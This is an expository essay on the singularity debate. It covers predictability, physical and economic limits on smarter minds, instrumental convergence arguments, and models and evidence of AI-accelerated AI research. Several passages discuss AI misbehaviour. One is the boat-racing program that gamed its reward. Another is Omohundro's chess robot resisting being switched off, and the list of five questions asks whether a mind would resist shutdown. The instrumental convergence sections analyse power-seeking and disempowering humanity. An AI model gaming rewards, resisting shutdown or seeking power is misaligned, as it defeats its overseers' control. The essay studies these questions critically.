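In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning with the chance if the player had made the program's choice instead, simulating 58 billion game patterns in total. Professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, and those new moves were more often good.

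Better play is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Professionals can memorise the openings a program plays most often without knowing why they work, and doing so raises their score, because a program evaluates every move. The rise in new moves is stronger evidence, but players could have learned these moves from a computer too, even if no earlier recorded game contains them.

People have even understood a stronger program's weaknesses well enough to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues trained a second program to find flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. This revealed that KataGo misjudged large groups of stones arranged in a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned to exploit this flaw and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. He could not have matched KataGo in an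 ordinary game, and he needed another program to find the flaw.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

The difference between checking an answer and understanding it is clearer in mathematics than in games, because readers can be certain that a proof is correct and still learn very little from it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees studied it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. To get more certainty, Hales led a project to write out every step in a form that a computer could verify, which his team finished in 2014.

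Proof-checking software, such as the widely used system Lean, accepts a proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checking program is small enough for people to inspect, so they can trust the result without following the argument. They still have to read and understand the definitions and the final statement, because a valid proof of a slightly different theorem is easy to mistake for a proof of the one they wanted.

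Checking a proof sometimes helps people understand it. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help verifying one of his theorems because he wasn't fully sure of the proof. Volunteers finished verifying it in 2022 using Lean, a proof-checking program. Scholze said the work had taught him why his argument worked. But he had written the proof himself, and the volunteers could ask him what he meant.

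A much larger test began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, along with the announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026), they include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

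Mathematicians have not had time to judge most of the manuscripts. A reader who gave each one a week would need almost fourteen years, and a week is not long for a research paper in an unfamiliar field. Lean can check much sooner whether the formal proofs are correct. To find out whether people understand the proofs, mathematicians will have to try using the methods to prove something that the model didn't.

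## What can still be predicted

People may be able to predict something about a world that contains a smarter mind even if they can't understand that mind. Bostrom argued in the 1998 exchange that anyone who wants the singularity to go well has to assume this. If nobody could know anything about the world afterwards, he wrote, nobody could anticipate how their actions beforehand would affect it, so nobody would have a reason to try to make it a good one.

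Influencing how the singularity turns out doesn't take much foresight. A person has a reason to prefer one action to another if she thinks the first makes a good outcome even slightly more likely, say 51% instead of 50%. The strong unknowability claim rules out even that judgment, so anyone who accepts the claim has no grounds for supporting a careful laboratory over a reckless one.

People have sometimes called the singularity unpredictable while also predicting its effects. In 1997 Dan Clemmensen proposed on a mailing list that people should bring about the singularity before anyone learned to design "evil goo", a nanotechnological weapon. He also defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied in *Re: Black Goo* (1997) that one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence would mean there was no such singularity for him. Clemmensen's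 plan already depended on such a prediction, namely that the world would be safer from goo after the singularity than before it.

Bostrom's objection shows that the strong claim would leave people without guidance, but not that the claim is false. David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, accepts much of that claim but argues that it gives some people a reason to act. Because nobody can judge posthuman life before it exists, people who want to understand and evaluate it have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman (Roden 2011). He prefers becoming posthuman, because people who do so may be able to shape what posthuman life is like. But that is a prediction about posthuman life. And if people had no idea whether the result would be good, curiosity would be a poor reason to try something they might not be able to undo.

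Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, which shares its title with the institute's essay, argues that people can have an urgent reason to act even when they can't predict what will happen. Its example is a terrorist who wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but everyone has a reason to act now. This is true, but only because people know what nuclear bombs do.

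Sandberg complained that claims of unpredictability hinder research. Many discussions, he wrote, end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as believers end an argument with "It is the Will of God". Hanson reported that some of Vinge's fans scolded people for trying to analyse that world, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds himself, and that if the takeoff was soft, doing so was "a matter of life and death". His reply implies that he thought something could be known about the world after the singularity.

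### Limits that intelligence doesn't remove

Michael Nielsen counted a future as predictable if people have grounds for giving some possibilities a higher probability than others. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but the evidence beforehand strongly favoured him. Nielsen then split Vinge's position into three hypotheses:

- **Dominant AI:** within a few decades, machines will dominate every area of life on Earth in which human superiority has mattered.
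- **Incomprehensibility:** if that happens, people will be unable to make predictions beyond that point.
- **Defeatism:** new technology will make everything possible that the laws of physics allow, so trying to predict is pointless.

He thought Dominant AI highly questionable. People and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly don't want the same things, and smarter machines might likewise settle in a niche that people don't use. Human affairs would then stay about as predictable as they are now. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that such minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he worried that second-rate superhumans might stay behind on Earth.

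Against defeatism, Nielsen pointed out that people don't yet know what the laws of physics allow, and can find out more without knowing anything about the minds concerned. Special relativity gives an example. If a signal travels at speed u and takes time t, an observer moving in the same direction at speed v measures its travel time as

t′ = t(1 − uv/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. For a signal at twice the speed of light, t′ is negative whenever v is more than half the speed of light, so for that observer the signal arrives before it leaves. If the observer moves fast enough and answers by the same method, the answer can arrive before the question. Physicists have no evidence that messages can travel into the past, and good reasons to think that they can't.

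The speed of light would matter more to a fast mind than it does to people. Light takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human would experience this as a wait of 30 days. Such a mind would probably keep the parts of itself that need to communicate close together, and people can predict this without knowing what information those parts exchange.

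Nielsen's next example is that an unknown quantum state, the full description of something like a single particle of light, can't be copied. Physicists measure how alike two states are by their overlap, which is 1 for identical states and 0 for states that a measurement can always tell apart. If a machine copied both of two states with overlap s, the resulting pairs would have overlap s². Quantum mechanics keeps the overlap the same, so s would have to equal s², which is true only when s is 0 or 1. So no machine can copy every state. Two groups noticed this in 1982 using physics from the 1920s, and existing theories may imply other limits that no one has noticed yet.

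Even a superhuman spy couldn't secretly copy an encryption key sent as suitably prepared particles of light, because the attempt would disturb some of the particles and the receiver could detect the errors. But such a spy might bribe the receiver or find a fault in the equipment that the engineers had missed.

Mathematics sets limits too. Working out what a computer circuit does is easy if someone can go through its gates one at a time. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, a short description specifies a far larger circuit. If the description identifies each gate by a 200-digit binary number, the circuit can have about 10⁶⁰ gates. Computer scientists have proved that the time an ordinary computer needs for the worst cases of this problem grows exponentially with the length of the description. Nielsen wrote that they had proved the same for quantum computers. Most experts believe that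 quantum computers have this limit too, but no proof is known.

Results like this rule out less than one might hope. Playing chess perfectly on boards of any size is just as hard in the worst case, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov without playing perfectly. A smarter mind could also settle for a good approximation or avoid the hardest cases.

Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, people could attain any goal they could state and whose success they could measure. He accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain out of reach. Nielsen admitted that the limits he had identified were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure that people could say much about future political and economic institutions.

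### Competition and scarcity

Hanson thought we could learn something about those institutions from economics. He drew on the sciences of mind to argue, in *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998) and elsewhere, that people can understand smarter minds, but he based his forecasts mainly on scarcity and competition.

Robin Hanson's 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First" considers a world in which people can copy scanned human minds as easily as other software. If an upload costs $10 a day to run and earns $100 a day, someone has a reason to make another copy. Each copy adds to the supply of workers and so lowers pay, until pay is close to $10 and copying is no longer worthwhile. This wage forecast doesn't depend on what kind of work the uploads do.

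Selection supports similar predictions, and doesn't require the minds to be rational. If two kinds of mind start equally common, and one doubles its numbers every month while the other takes two months, the faster kind will outnumber the slower by 4,096 to 1 after two years. A forecaster who knew nothing else about the minds could still expect most of them to be good at getting themselves copied.

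Both forecasts assume that there are several independent minds, that something they need is scarce, and that nobody can restrict the copying. In his 1998 commentary, Yudkowsky asked whether superhuman minds would have conflicting goals or limited resources, and whether there would be more than one of them. Resources would be limited, at least over any given period, because the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and no mind could collect more sunlight than that. The number of independent minds is much harder to predict. Bostrom agreed that economic reasoning would apply to several competing agents, but suspected that there might be only one. A single mind that ran a billion cooperative copies of itself would have no labour market, so Hanson's argument for low wages would not apply.

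### What insects get right about people

Hal Finney, a programmer, thought that predictions like Hanson's were possible even if people were like insects beside smarter minds. In the mailing-list posts by Finney and colleagues, he wrote that insects probably don't understand anything and may be more like nature's robots, but that their instincts amount to a model of the world, which includes people. He asked how well that model predicts people, at the level of detail that insects need.

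Insects respond fairly well to humans, who are much smarter than they are. A butterfly flies away from large animals, including humans, some of whom are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people for thousands of years. None of these insects could predict an election or a symphony, but they correctly treat a person as a threat, a warm place or a source of crumbs. Finney concluded that people might also be able to work out a few simple things about smarter minds while understanding almost nothing of their thoughts.

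However, his examples are all insects that did well. The Rocky Mountain locust formed swarms of trillions in the 1870s and was extinct by the early 20th century, probably because farmers had ploughed and irrigated the river valleys where it laid its eggs, and it had no instincts for dealing with ploughs. The cockroach's model of people is good because cockroaches with worse ones died over many generations, and humanity would not have many generations to adapt.

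### The track hypothesis

People trying to predict a superintelligence have an advantage over a cockroach trying to predict people, because people would be making the mind they want to predict. In his 1998 commentary, Bostrom tried to use this advantage to make forecasting possible. He argued that the makers of the first superintelligence could influence its values. It would keep those values, because intelligence alone gives a mind no reason to rebel and adopt worthier ones, and its technology would let it rearrange the world to suit them. A forecaster would therefore need only a list of the values that influential people are likely to hold when somebody builds it.

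Each value on the list has what Bostrom called an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. According to his track hypothesis, possible futures are like tracks, and once events are on one, they continue to the attractor at its end. If the makers cared only about pleasure, for example, matter throughout the colonised part of space would gradually take whatever form produces the most pleasure.

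The hypothesis fails if the makers can't give the mind the values they intend. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that its researchers had trained to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to race, but rewarded it for scoring points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

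Bostrom thought in 1998 that unintended values would require a serious mistake. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) sets out why many researchers now expect such mistakes. One reason is the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so making a machine smarter doesn't make its goals match people's. Another is that its makers may be unable to check its goals with much confidence before deploying it. Tarsney thinks it is unclear how hard this problem will be.

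Even if the makers succeeded, one set of values would have to prevail. A laboratory's staff, investors and government may want different things, and so may a rival laboratory. If several minds with different values shared power, the result would depend on how strong each one was, and might be a compromise that none of them would have chosen.

Predicting what a mind will do from its values also requires those values to last. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality, in the sense of taking suitable means to one's goals, doesn't require a mind to keep those goals. A mind that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal of its own. One objection is that before the change, the mind still has the old goal and can see that dropping it will make success less likely. A mind that judged every action by its current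 goals would treat this as a reason not to drop the goal. Still, the paper's argument shows that a forecaster who relies on fixed values is assuming something about how the mind works beyond its being rational.

Bostrom also saw that someone could know exactly which value will prevail and still not know what the world will look like, because it may be hard to compute which arrangement is best. Fitting 17 equal squares, without overlaps, into the smallest possible larger square is a much smaller problem of this kind. The goal is clear, but the best arrangement found so far has several squares tilted at odd angles, and nobody has proved that it can't be improved. A forecaster who knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure would have the far harder task of working out which arrangement of atoms produces the most pleasure.

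### Means that would serve many goals

If a mind's makers can't be sure what goals it will have, forecasters may have to predict its behavior without knowing them. Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that this is possible. For example, a robot built only to play chess can't win games while it is switched off, so a sufficiently clever one would try to prevent that unless its makers took precautions. It would also try to get more computing power, because that would help it play better.

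Bostrom generalised the argument in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). He listed five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals, becoming smarter, having better technology and acquiring resources. Philosophers call this thesis instrumental convergence, and later writers have often added power to the list. Bostrom had already predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Spreading would give it more matter and energy, which would help with almost any large project.

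In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some of these things would be useful to have but doubts that a smart mind would therefore pursue them. He observes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to redesign its brain first.

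Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to help, or promote, a goal. A natural answer is that something promotes a goal by making it more probable, but this depends on the alternative it is compared with. Getting a car promotes the delivery of milk compared with standing still, but not compared with walking to the shop next door.

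### Choosing with random desires

Gallow tested the thesis by treating a mind's desires as random. In his model, each possible world has a number for how much the mind wants it. The forecaster expects the same number for every world, thinks the actual number is as likely to be above that average as the same distance below it, and learns nothing about one world's number from another's. The mind then chooses the option with the highest expected value.

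In a single decision between two options, such a mind is equally likely to prefer either one. This is true even if one option is to collect resources and the other is to leave them alone. With three or more options a bias appears, in favour of those that leave less to chance. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the spread in an option's possible value is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + … )

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. For an option with one certain result this is 1, and for one that might lead equally to any of four worlds it is 1/2. An average over four worlds is seldom very good or very bad. The certain option is therefore more often the best one available, and also more often the worst.

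This bias doesn't favour the items on Bostrom's list. Gallow suggests that a mind that makes itself smarter leaves, if anything, more to chance, because it can't predict what it will choose afterwards.

He also proved that when a mind with random desires faces n options, its chance of choosing any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The minimum applies to an option that leaves so much to chance that its value is nearly always average. The mind chooses it only if the other n − 1 options all turn out below average, and each has a 1/2 chance of doing so. If one of three options were to disempower humanity, the mind would take it at least a quarter of the time. With ten options, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.2%, so it depends more on how someone counts the options than on how dangerous the mind is.

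When a mind makes several decisions in a row, Gallow finds biases towards keeping its desires and towards early choices that leave more choices open later. The second bias sounds like a desire for power, but Gallow describes an opposing bias in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a discussion of a draft of his paper. There are more plans that involve seeking power, but they are also less predictable, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given case.

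A mind's choice can depend on both the number of options and how predictable their results are. Suppose a door on the left leads to two options, a door on the right leads to three, and the mind picks the option with the highest expected value. If all five are equally predictable, it goes right 60% of the time. If instead the left options have certain results, while the right options depend so much on chance that their expected value is always close to average, it goes right only when both left options are below average, which happens 25% of the time.

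### Tarsney's partial defence of power

Tarsney agrees with Gallow that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the idea contains some truth. He defines power as the range of probabilities that an agent can bring about. For example, suppose a mind can influence which of three outcomes occurs. In a weak position, it can set their probabilities as it likes as long as none falls below 25%, so it can give its favourite at most 50%. In a strong position, the minimum is 10%, so it can give its favourite up to 80%.

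Unless the mind is indifferent between all the outcomes, it will prefer the strong position, whichever outcome it favours, and would even take risks to get there. If it valued its favourite outcome at 1 and everything else at 0, staying where it is would be worth 0.5 and the strong position 0.8. It would then accept up to a 37.5% chance of ending up with nothing, because the remaining 62.5% chance of the strong position is also worth 0.5. Survival fits the definition too. A mind that no longer exists can't influence anything, whereas one that survives could usually get the same result by doing nothing, and also has other options.

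Few real choices are this simple. One position might give better control over the climate and another over the stock market, so neither position's range of achievable probabilities includes the other's. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of positions, so in many decisions the theory doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know the mind's goals. It helps most when a mind has a good chance of absolute power. A mind that could bring about any outcome at will could give outcomes any probabilities it chose, so that position ranks above all others.

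Tarsney and Gallow reach different results partly because they allow minds to care about different things. Gallow's random desires cover everything about the world, including what the mind did to bring it about. A mind might want the digits of π and also want, for its own sake, never to have asked for another computer. Tarsney compares positions only by the final outcomes they make available, so two routes to the same outcome count as the same. Gallow's approach better represents complete ignorance of a mind's goals. But companies don't choose a machine's goals at random, and Gallow himself considers it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. If the system mostly cares about results, Tarsney's model fits it better, but a forecaster who knows this is no longer completely ignorant of its goals.

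*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's criticism, arguing that predictions of power-seeking need substantial assumptions about the machines, including technical ones about how engineers build them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a mind might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. States also seek power, but not all of them try to wipe out their rivals, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live in them.

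### Five questions about a world with smarter minds

1. **Could a smarter mind on Earth ask a machine on Mars a question and get the answer within five minutes?** Physics answers this one, and the answer is no. Light takes about three minutes each way even when the planets are at their closest.
2. **What would an hour of routine mental work cost?** Competition gives an answer if many independent minds offer the work and anyone can copy them. The price would be close to the cost of running a copy for an hour. If a single mind controlled everything, there might be no price.
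3. **Would the mind let people switch it off?** This depends on its goals, but a forecaster needs to know only roughly what they are. A mind that cares about some future result, and expects to be useful in bringing it about, has a reason to resist. Its makers might have given it a stronger wish to obey, if they knew how.
4. **Would there still be forests?** Goals decide this too, and here a rough idea of them isn't enough. Physics permits a world with forests and a world without them. A mind that valued forests could protect them, while one that valued only computing would probably find another use for the land.
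5. **What would the mind discover first?** Nothing answers this. The laws of physics rule out some discoveries, and the mind's goals might suggest which subject it would study, but nobody can foresee the discovery itself, for the reason Popper gave.

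## Whether smarter minds would speed up progress

Nobody can foresee what a smarter mind would discover first, but Vinge thought its discoveries would come faster than human ones. In his 1993 essay, he expected the singularity to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he imagined a post-human era beginning within a month or two of the first superhuman machine, or even a day or two. He later left speed out of his definition, but he still thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome.

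### Testing ideas without building them

Vinge's argument starts from how designs improve. New designs must be tested, and natural selection tests them by building them. In Vinge's words, "the world acts as its own simulator". For example, naturalists first recorded a dark peppered moth in Manchester in 1848, when soot was blackening the trees, and by 1895 about 98% of the moths there were dark. The change took nearly fifty generations, during which birds ate many pale moths.

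People carry a rough model of the world in their heads and can use it to test ideas before acting. For example, a person who wanted to hide against a sooty tree could imagine wearing a white coat, see that it would fail, and choose a black one within a few seconds. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations much faster would make an advance like the one that separated people from other animals. Hal Finney added in a mailing-list post that the simulations could also be larger and more detailed than any a human mind can manage.

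Simulation can best replace experiments when the rules are known. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because the rules of chess are short and complete, and DeepMind reported that it overtook the leading chess engine after about four hours of training. Nobody knows the biology of dementia well enough to simulate a drug trial. A smarter mind might choose better drugs to test, but it would still have to give them to patients and wait, at least until it understood the disease well enough to simulate the trial.

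Vinge also expected faster progress to include the creation of still smarter minds, "on a still-shorter time scale". Good had described this loop in 1965.

### Chalmers's version of the loop

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's short passage into a numbered argument in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He used AI+ for a machine more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let δ be the amount by which it exceeds its creator. In simplified form, the argument runs:

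1. If an AI+ exists, there is a first one, AI₁.
2. Whenever a machine AIₙ exists, it will create a machine AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ, unless something prevents this.
3. If this goes on for long enough, one of the machines will be an AI++.
4. So if an AI+ exists, there will be an AI++, unless something prevents it.

Because every step is at least δ, enough steps will cross any finite gap. The second premise is the doubtful one. Chalmers supported it with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

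Suppose instead that each percentage gain is half the previous one: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. The gains never stop, but intelligence levels off about 21% above the human level. Chalmers recognised diminishing returns as a possible obstacle but doubted that they would set in so early. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This example shows that small differences between designers can matter a lot for one problem, but it leaves open whether the next problem will be harder.

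Chalmers tried not to assume that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. His argument requires only that some ability helps its owner build systems with more of that ability, and that other important abilities tend to rise with it. He also allowed decades for the move from AI+ to AI++. The second premise doesn't limit how long each step takes, so the argument is more about how far the process would go than how fast.

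### One equation, three futures

A simple equation adds time:

dI/dt = kIᵖ

where the symbols have these meanings:

- I is the intelligence of the best available designer, starting at 1.
- dI/dt is the rate at which I rises.
- k sets the initial pace, here 0.05 a year, so I starts by rising at 5% a year.
- p describes how much a smarter designer speeds up further improvement.

When p is 1, a designer that is 10% more intelligent makes improvements 10% faster, so I grows by the same percentage every year, like money earning compound interest. As I rises, the percentage growth falls if p is below 1 and increases if p is above 1. After t years, I equals (1 + t/40)² for p = 0.5, e^(t/20) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/40)² for p = 1.5.

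| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 39 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

For p = 1.5, the equation must stop applying before year 40, because nothing real would become infinite. If Chalmers's proportionality holds and every generation takes the same time to build, the result is the ordinary exponential growth in the middle column, so proportionality alone is not enough for a runaway.

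After ten years, the three values differ by less than 15%, which a forecaster with imperfect measurements could easily miss. There is also no agreed unit for I. For p = 1.5, 1/√I falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the forty years, so someone who scored machines by 1 − 1/√I would see steady progress until the day of the supposed explosion. Whether progress accelerates depends partly on what people choose to measure, and costs or waiting times are safer choices than scores on an invented scale.

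### Moore's law applied to itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more dramatic example in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that programs of human ability then take over the work, running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

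2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky used the computing speeds of the time, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power to forecast a runaway in 2021, but it did not happen. The series is more useful as an illustration of how strange a trend becomes when its results speed up whoever is producing it. It would work as a forecast only if every doubling took the same amount of thought and no part of the work had to wait for anything except thought.

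The second assumption matters a great deal. If making a new generation of chips took at least a month however fast the designers thought, computers would eventually double in speed every month, becoming about 4,000 times faster each year. If it took at least a year, their speed would double once a year, only twice as often as before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such a delay in a mathematical model of AI research. In that model, the outcome depends on the length of the delay, how much a better system helps researchers, and how much harder further improvements become.

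### Easy gains first

Hanson criticized the assumption that every improvement takes the same amount of thought. In the 1998 exchange, he described a common picture in which an engineer repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter and the task never gets harder. If the first improvement takes a month, each later one takes about 1% less time than the last, and infinitely many are finished within 101 months. But if each improvement needs 2% more work than the one before, the engineer takes about 1% longer each time, its intelligence rises by roughly the same amount every month, and no explosion follows.

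Hanson thought people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average scores on intelligence tests rose greatly during the 20th century, but at a steady rate. Computers made engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because chips became harder to design as the tools improved.

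The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this effect in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) by dividing the rate of progress in a field by the research effort behind it. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the American economy as a whole had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. So with a fixed number of researchers, p would be well below 1.

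Moore's law kept its pace because the number of researchers grew 18-fold over about four decades. But a company could add artificial researchers as fast as it could supply computers to run them. If better research produced more and better artificial researchers quickly enough, progress could accelerate even as ideas became harder to find.

Hanson also argued that a gain in ability gives a one-time jump in output. If a smarter mind makes some calculation cheaper, the world becomes richer, and growth then returns to its old rate. This is right for most goods, but research produces further improvement, so doubling its speed raises the growth rate itself. The increase fades if ideas get harder to find and nothing speeds research up again, so how long it lasts depends on p.

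On the mailing list, Hanson observed that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years although brains ran at the same speed. He added that much faster processors had not brought a similar speedup in the 20th century. Finney replied that computers might still add too little to the world's total thinking to make a difference. Hanson answered that even if progress came to depend on total computing power, and that power kept growing at its usual rate, the economy might double every two years. He wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Doubling every two years means growing about 41% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy in recent decades. Such growth would fall short of Vinge's most dramatic predictions but would be unprecedented in economic history.

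Hanson expected very fast growth from another cause. In "Economics of the Singularity" (2008), he suggested that once machines could do almost all human work, the world economy might double in a week to a month, because factories could produce workers as quickly as other goods. Much of the possible acceleration could therefore come from having more minds, even if they were no smarter than people.

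### More's Surge

Max More, a philosopher and founder of the Extropy Institute, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that people would build machines with human-level intelligence, but saw no reason why those machines would immediately produce much smarter ones. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have that level of intelligence and haven't made people smarter. He thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

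The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks because they study brains that nobody can copy, pause or safely rewrite. A machine researcher could try a change on a copy of its own program and delete the copy if the change failed. But More is right that this doesn't guarantee progress, because a researcher who can test any change still needs a good idea of what to test.

More also expected the rest of the world to slow a smarter mind down, because it would still need experiments, money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and four months of waiting for results. A mind that thinks a million times faster would finish the thinking in about 16 seconds, but the project would still take four months instead of ten. That is only two and a half times as fast, unless the mind found a way to run fewer experiments.

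He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity seemed to improve much. Narayanan and Kapoor later made much the same point about AI. But the need for money can also speed up progress, because a company with a better AI system can sell it and spend the income on more computers, which help it build the next one.

More believed that a single superintelligence, or even a few, would make little difference to the world, and that millions of fast human-level minds would bring swift improvements but no radical break. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research considers what would happen if a company could run thousands or millions of copies of a system as good as a top human scientist. He estimates that fewer than a hundred people may be behind the biggest innovations in AI today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*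 (2025), by Davidson's colleagues at Forethought, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. That depends on whether a million researchers would find enough separate things to do, or would mostly wait to run the same experiments.

### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback has to be for AI progress to accelerate by itself. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing to train a model to a given level. By one measure, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. Higher efficiency leads to more capable models, which help researchers improve efficiency further.

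In simplified notation, the strength of the feedback is

E = s + r × c

where the symbols have these meanings:

- s is the percentage change in the speed of improvement caused directly by a 1% rise in efficiency. Harder ideas make it smaller.
- c is the percentage rise in the models' capability caused by a 1% rise in efficiency.
- r is the percentage rise in the speed of improvement caused by a 1% rise in capability.

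E plays the same role as p. If E is above 1, progress accelerates even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. For example, if s is 0.4, c is 0.5 and r is 0.8, E is 0.8 and growth slows. If the models become more useful to researchers and r rises to 1.4, E becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up.

In this model, an intelligence explosion doesn't necessarily follow once machines can design better machines, although Good had written that it "unquestionably" would. AI systems could take over all the research and E could still be below 1, because improvements had become too hard to find. E could also pass 1 while a fixed staff of human researchers was still doing part of the work.

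E can also fall again after passing 1, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve. Some processes also have limits on how much they can improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

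Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that each point raises it by about 9%. At that rate, a ten-point gain would raise research productivity about 2.4-fold, short of the fourfold increase needed. They found signs that the increase per point had been growing.

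These numbers deserve little weight. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The equation is more useful than the estimate because it gives AI companies a list of things to measure.

### What happened at Anthropic

Anthropic has published several measures of its own progress, but they are hard to compare. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a growing share of AI-led work doesn't by itself mean that research is going faster.

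The amount of code is also hard to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and that is a big assumption, since AI systems can easily write more code than a task needs.

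According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident in that judgement because its models were reaching the maximum score on its most concrete tests.

METR then examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports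 METR's view that the public August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR's finding is the best evidence so far that better AI systems speed up the development of even better ones. But it has serious weaknesses, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster. METR put the true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

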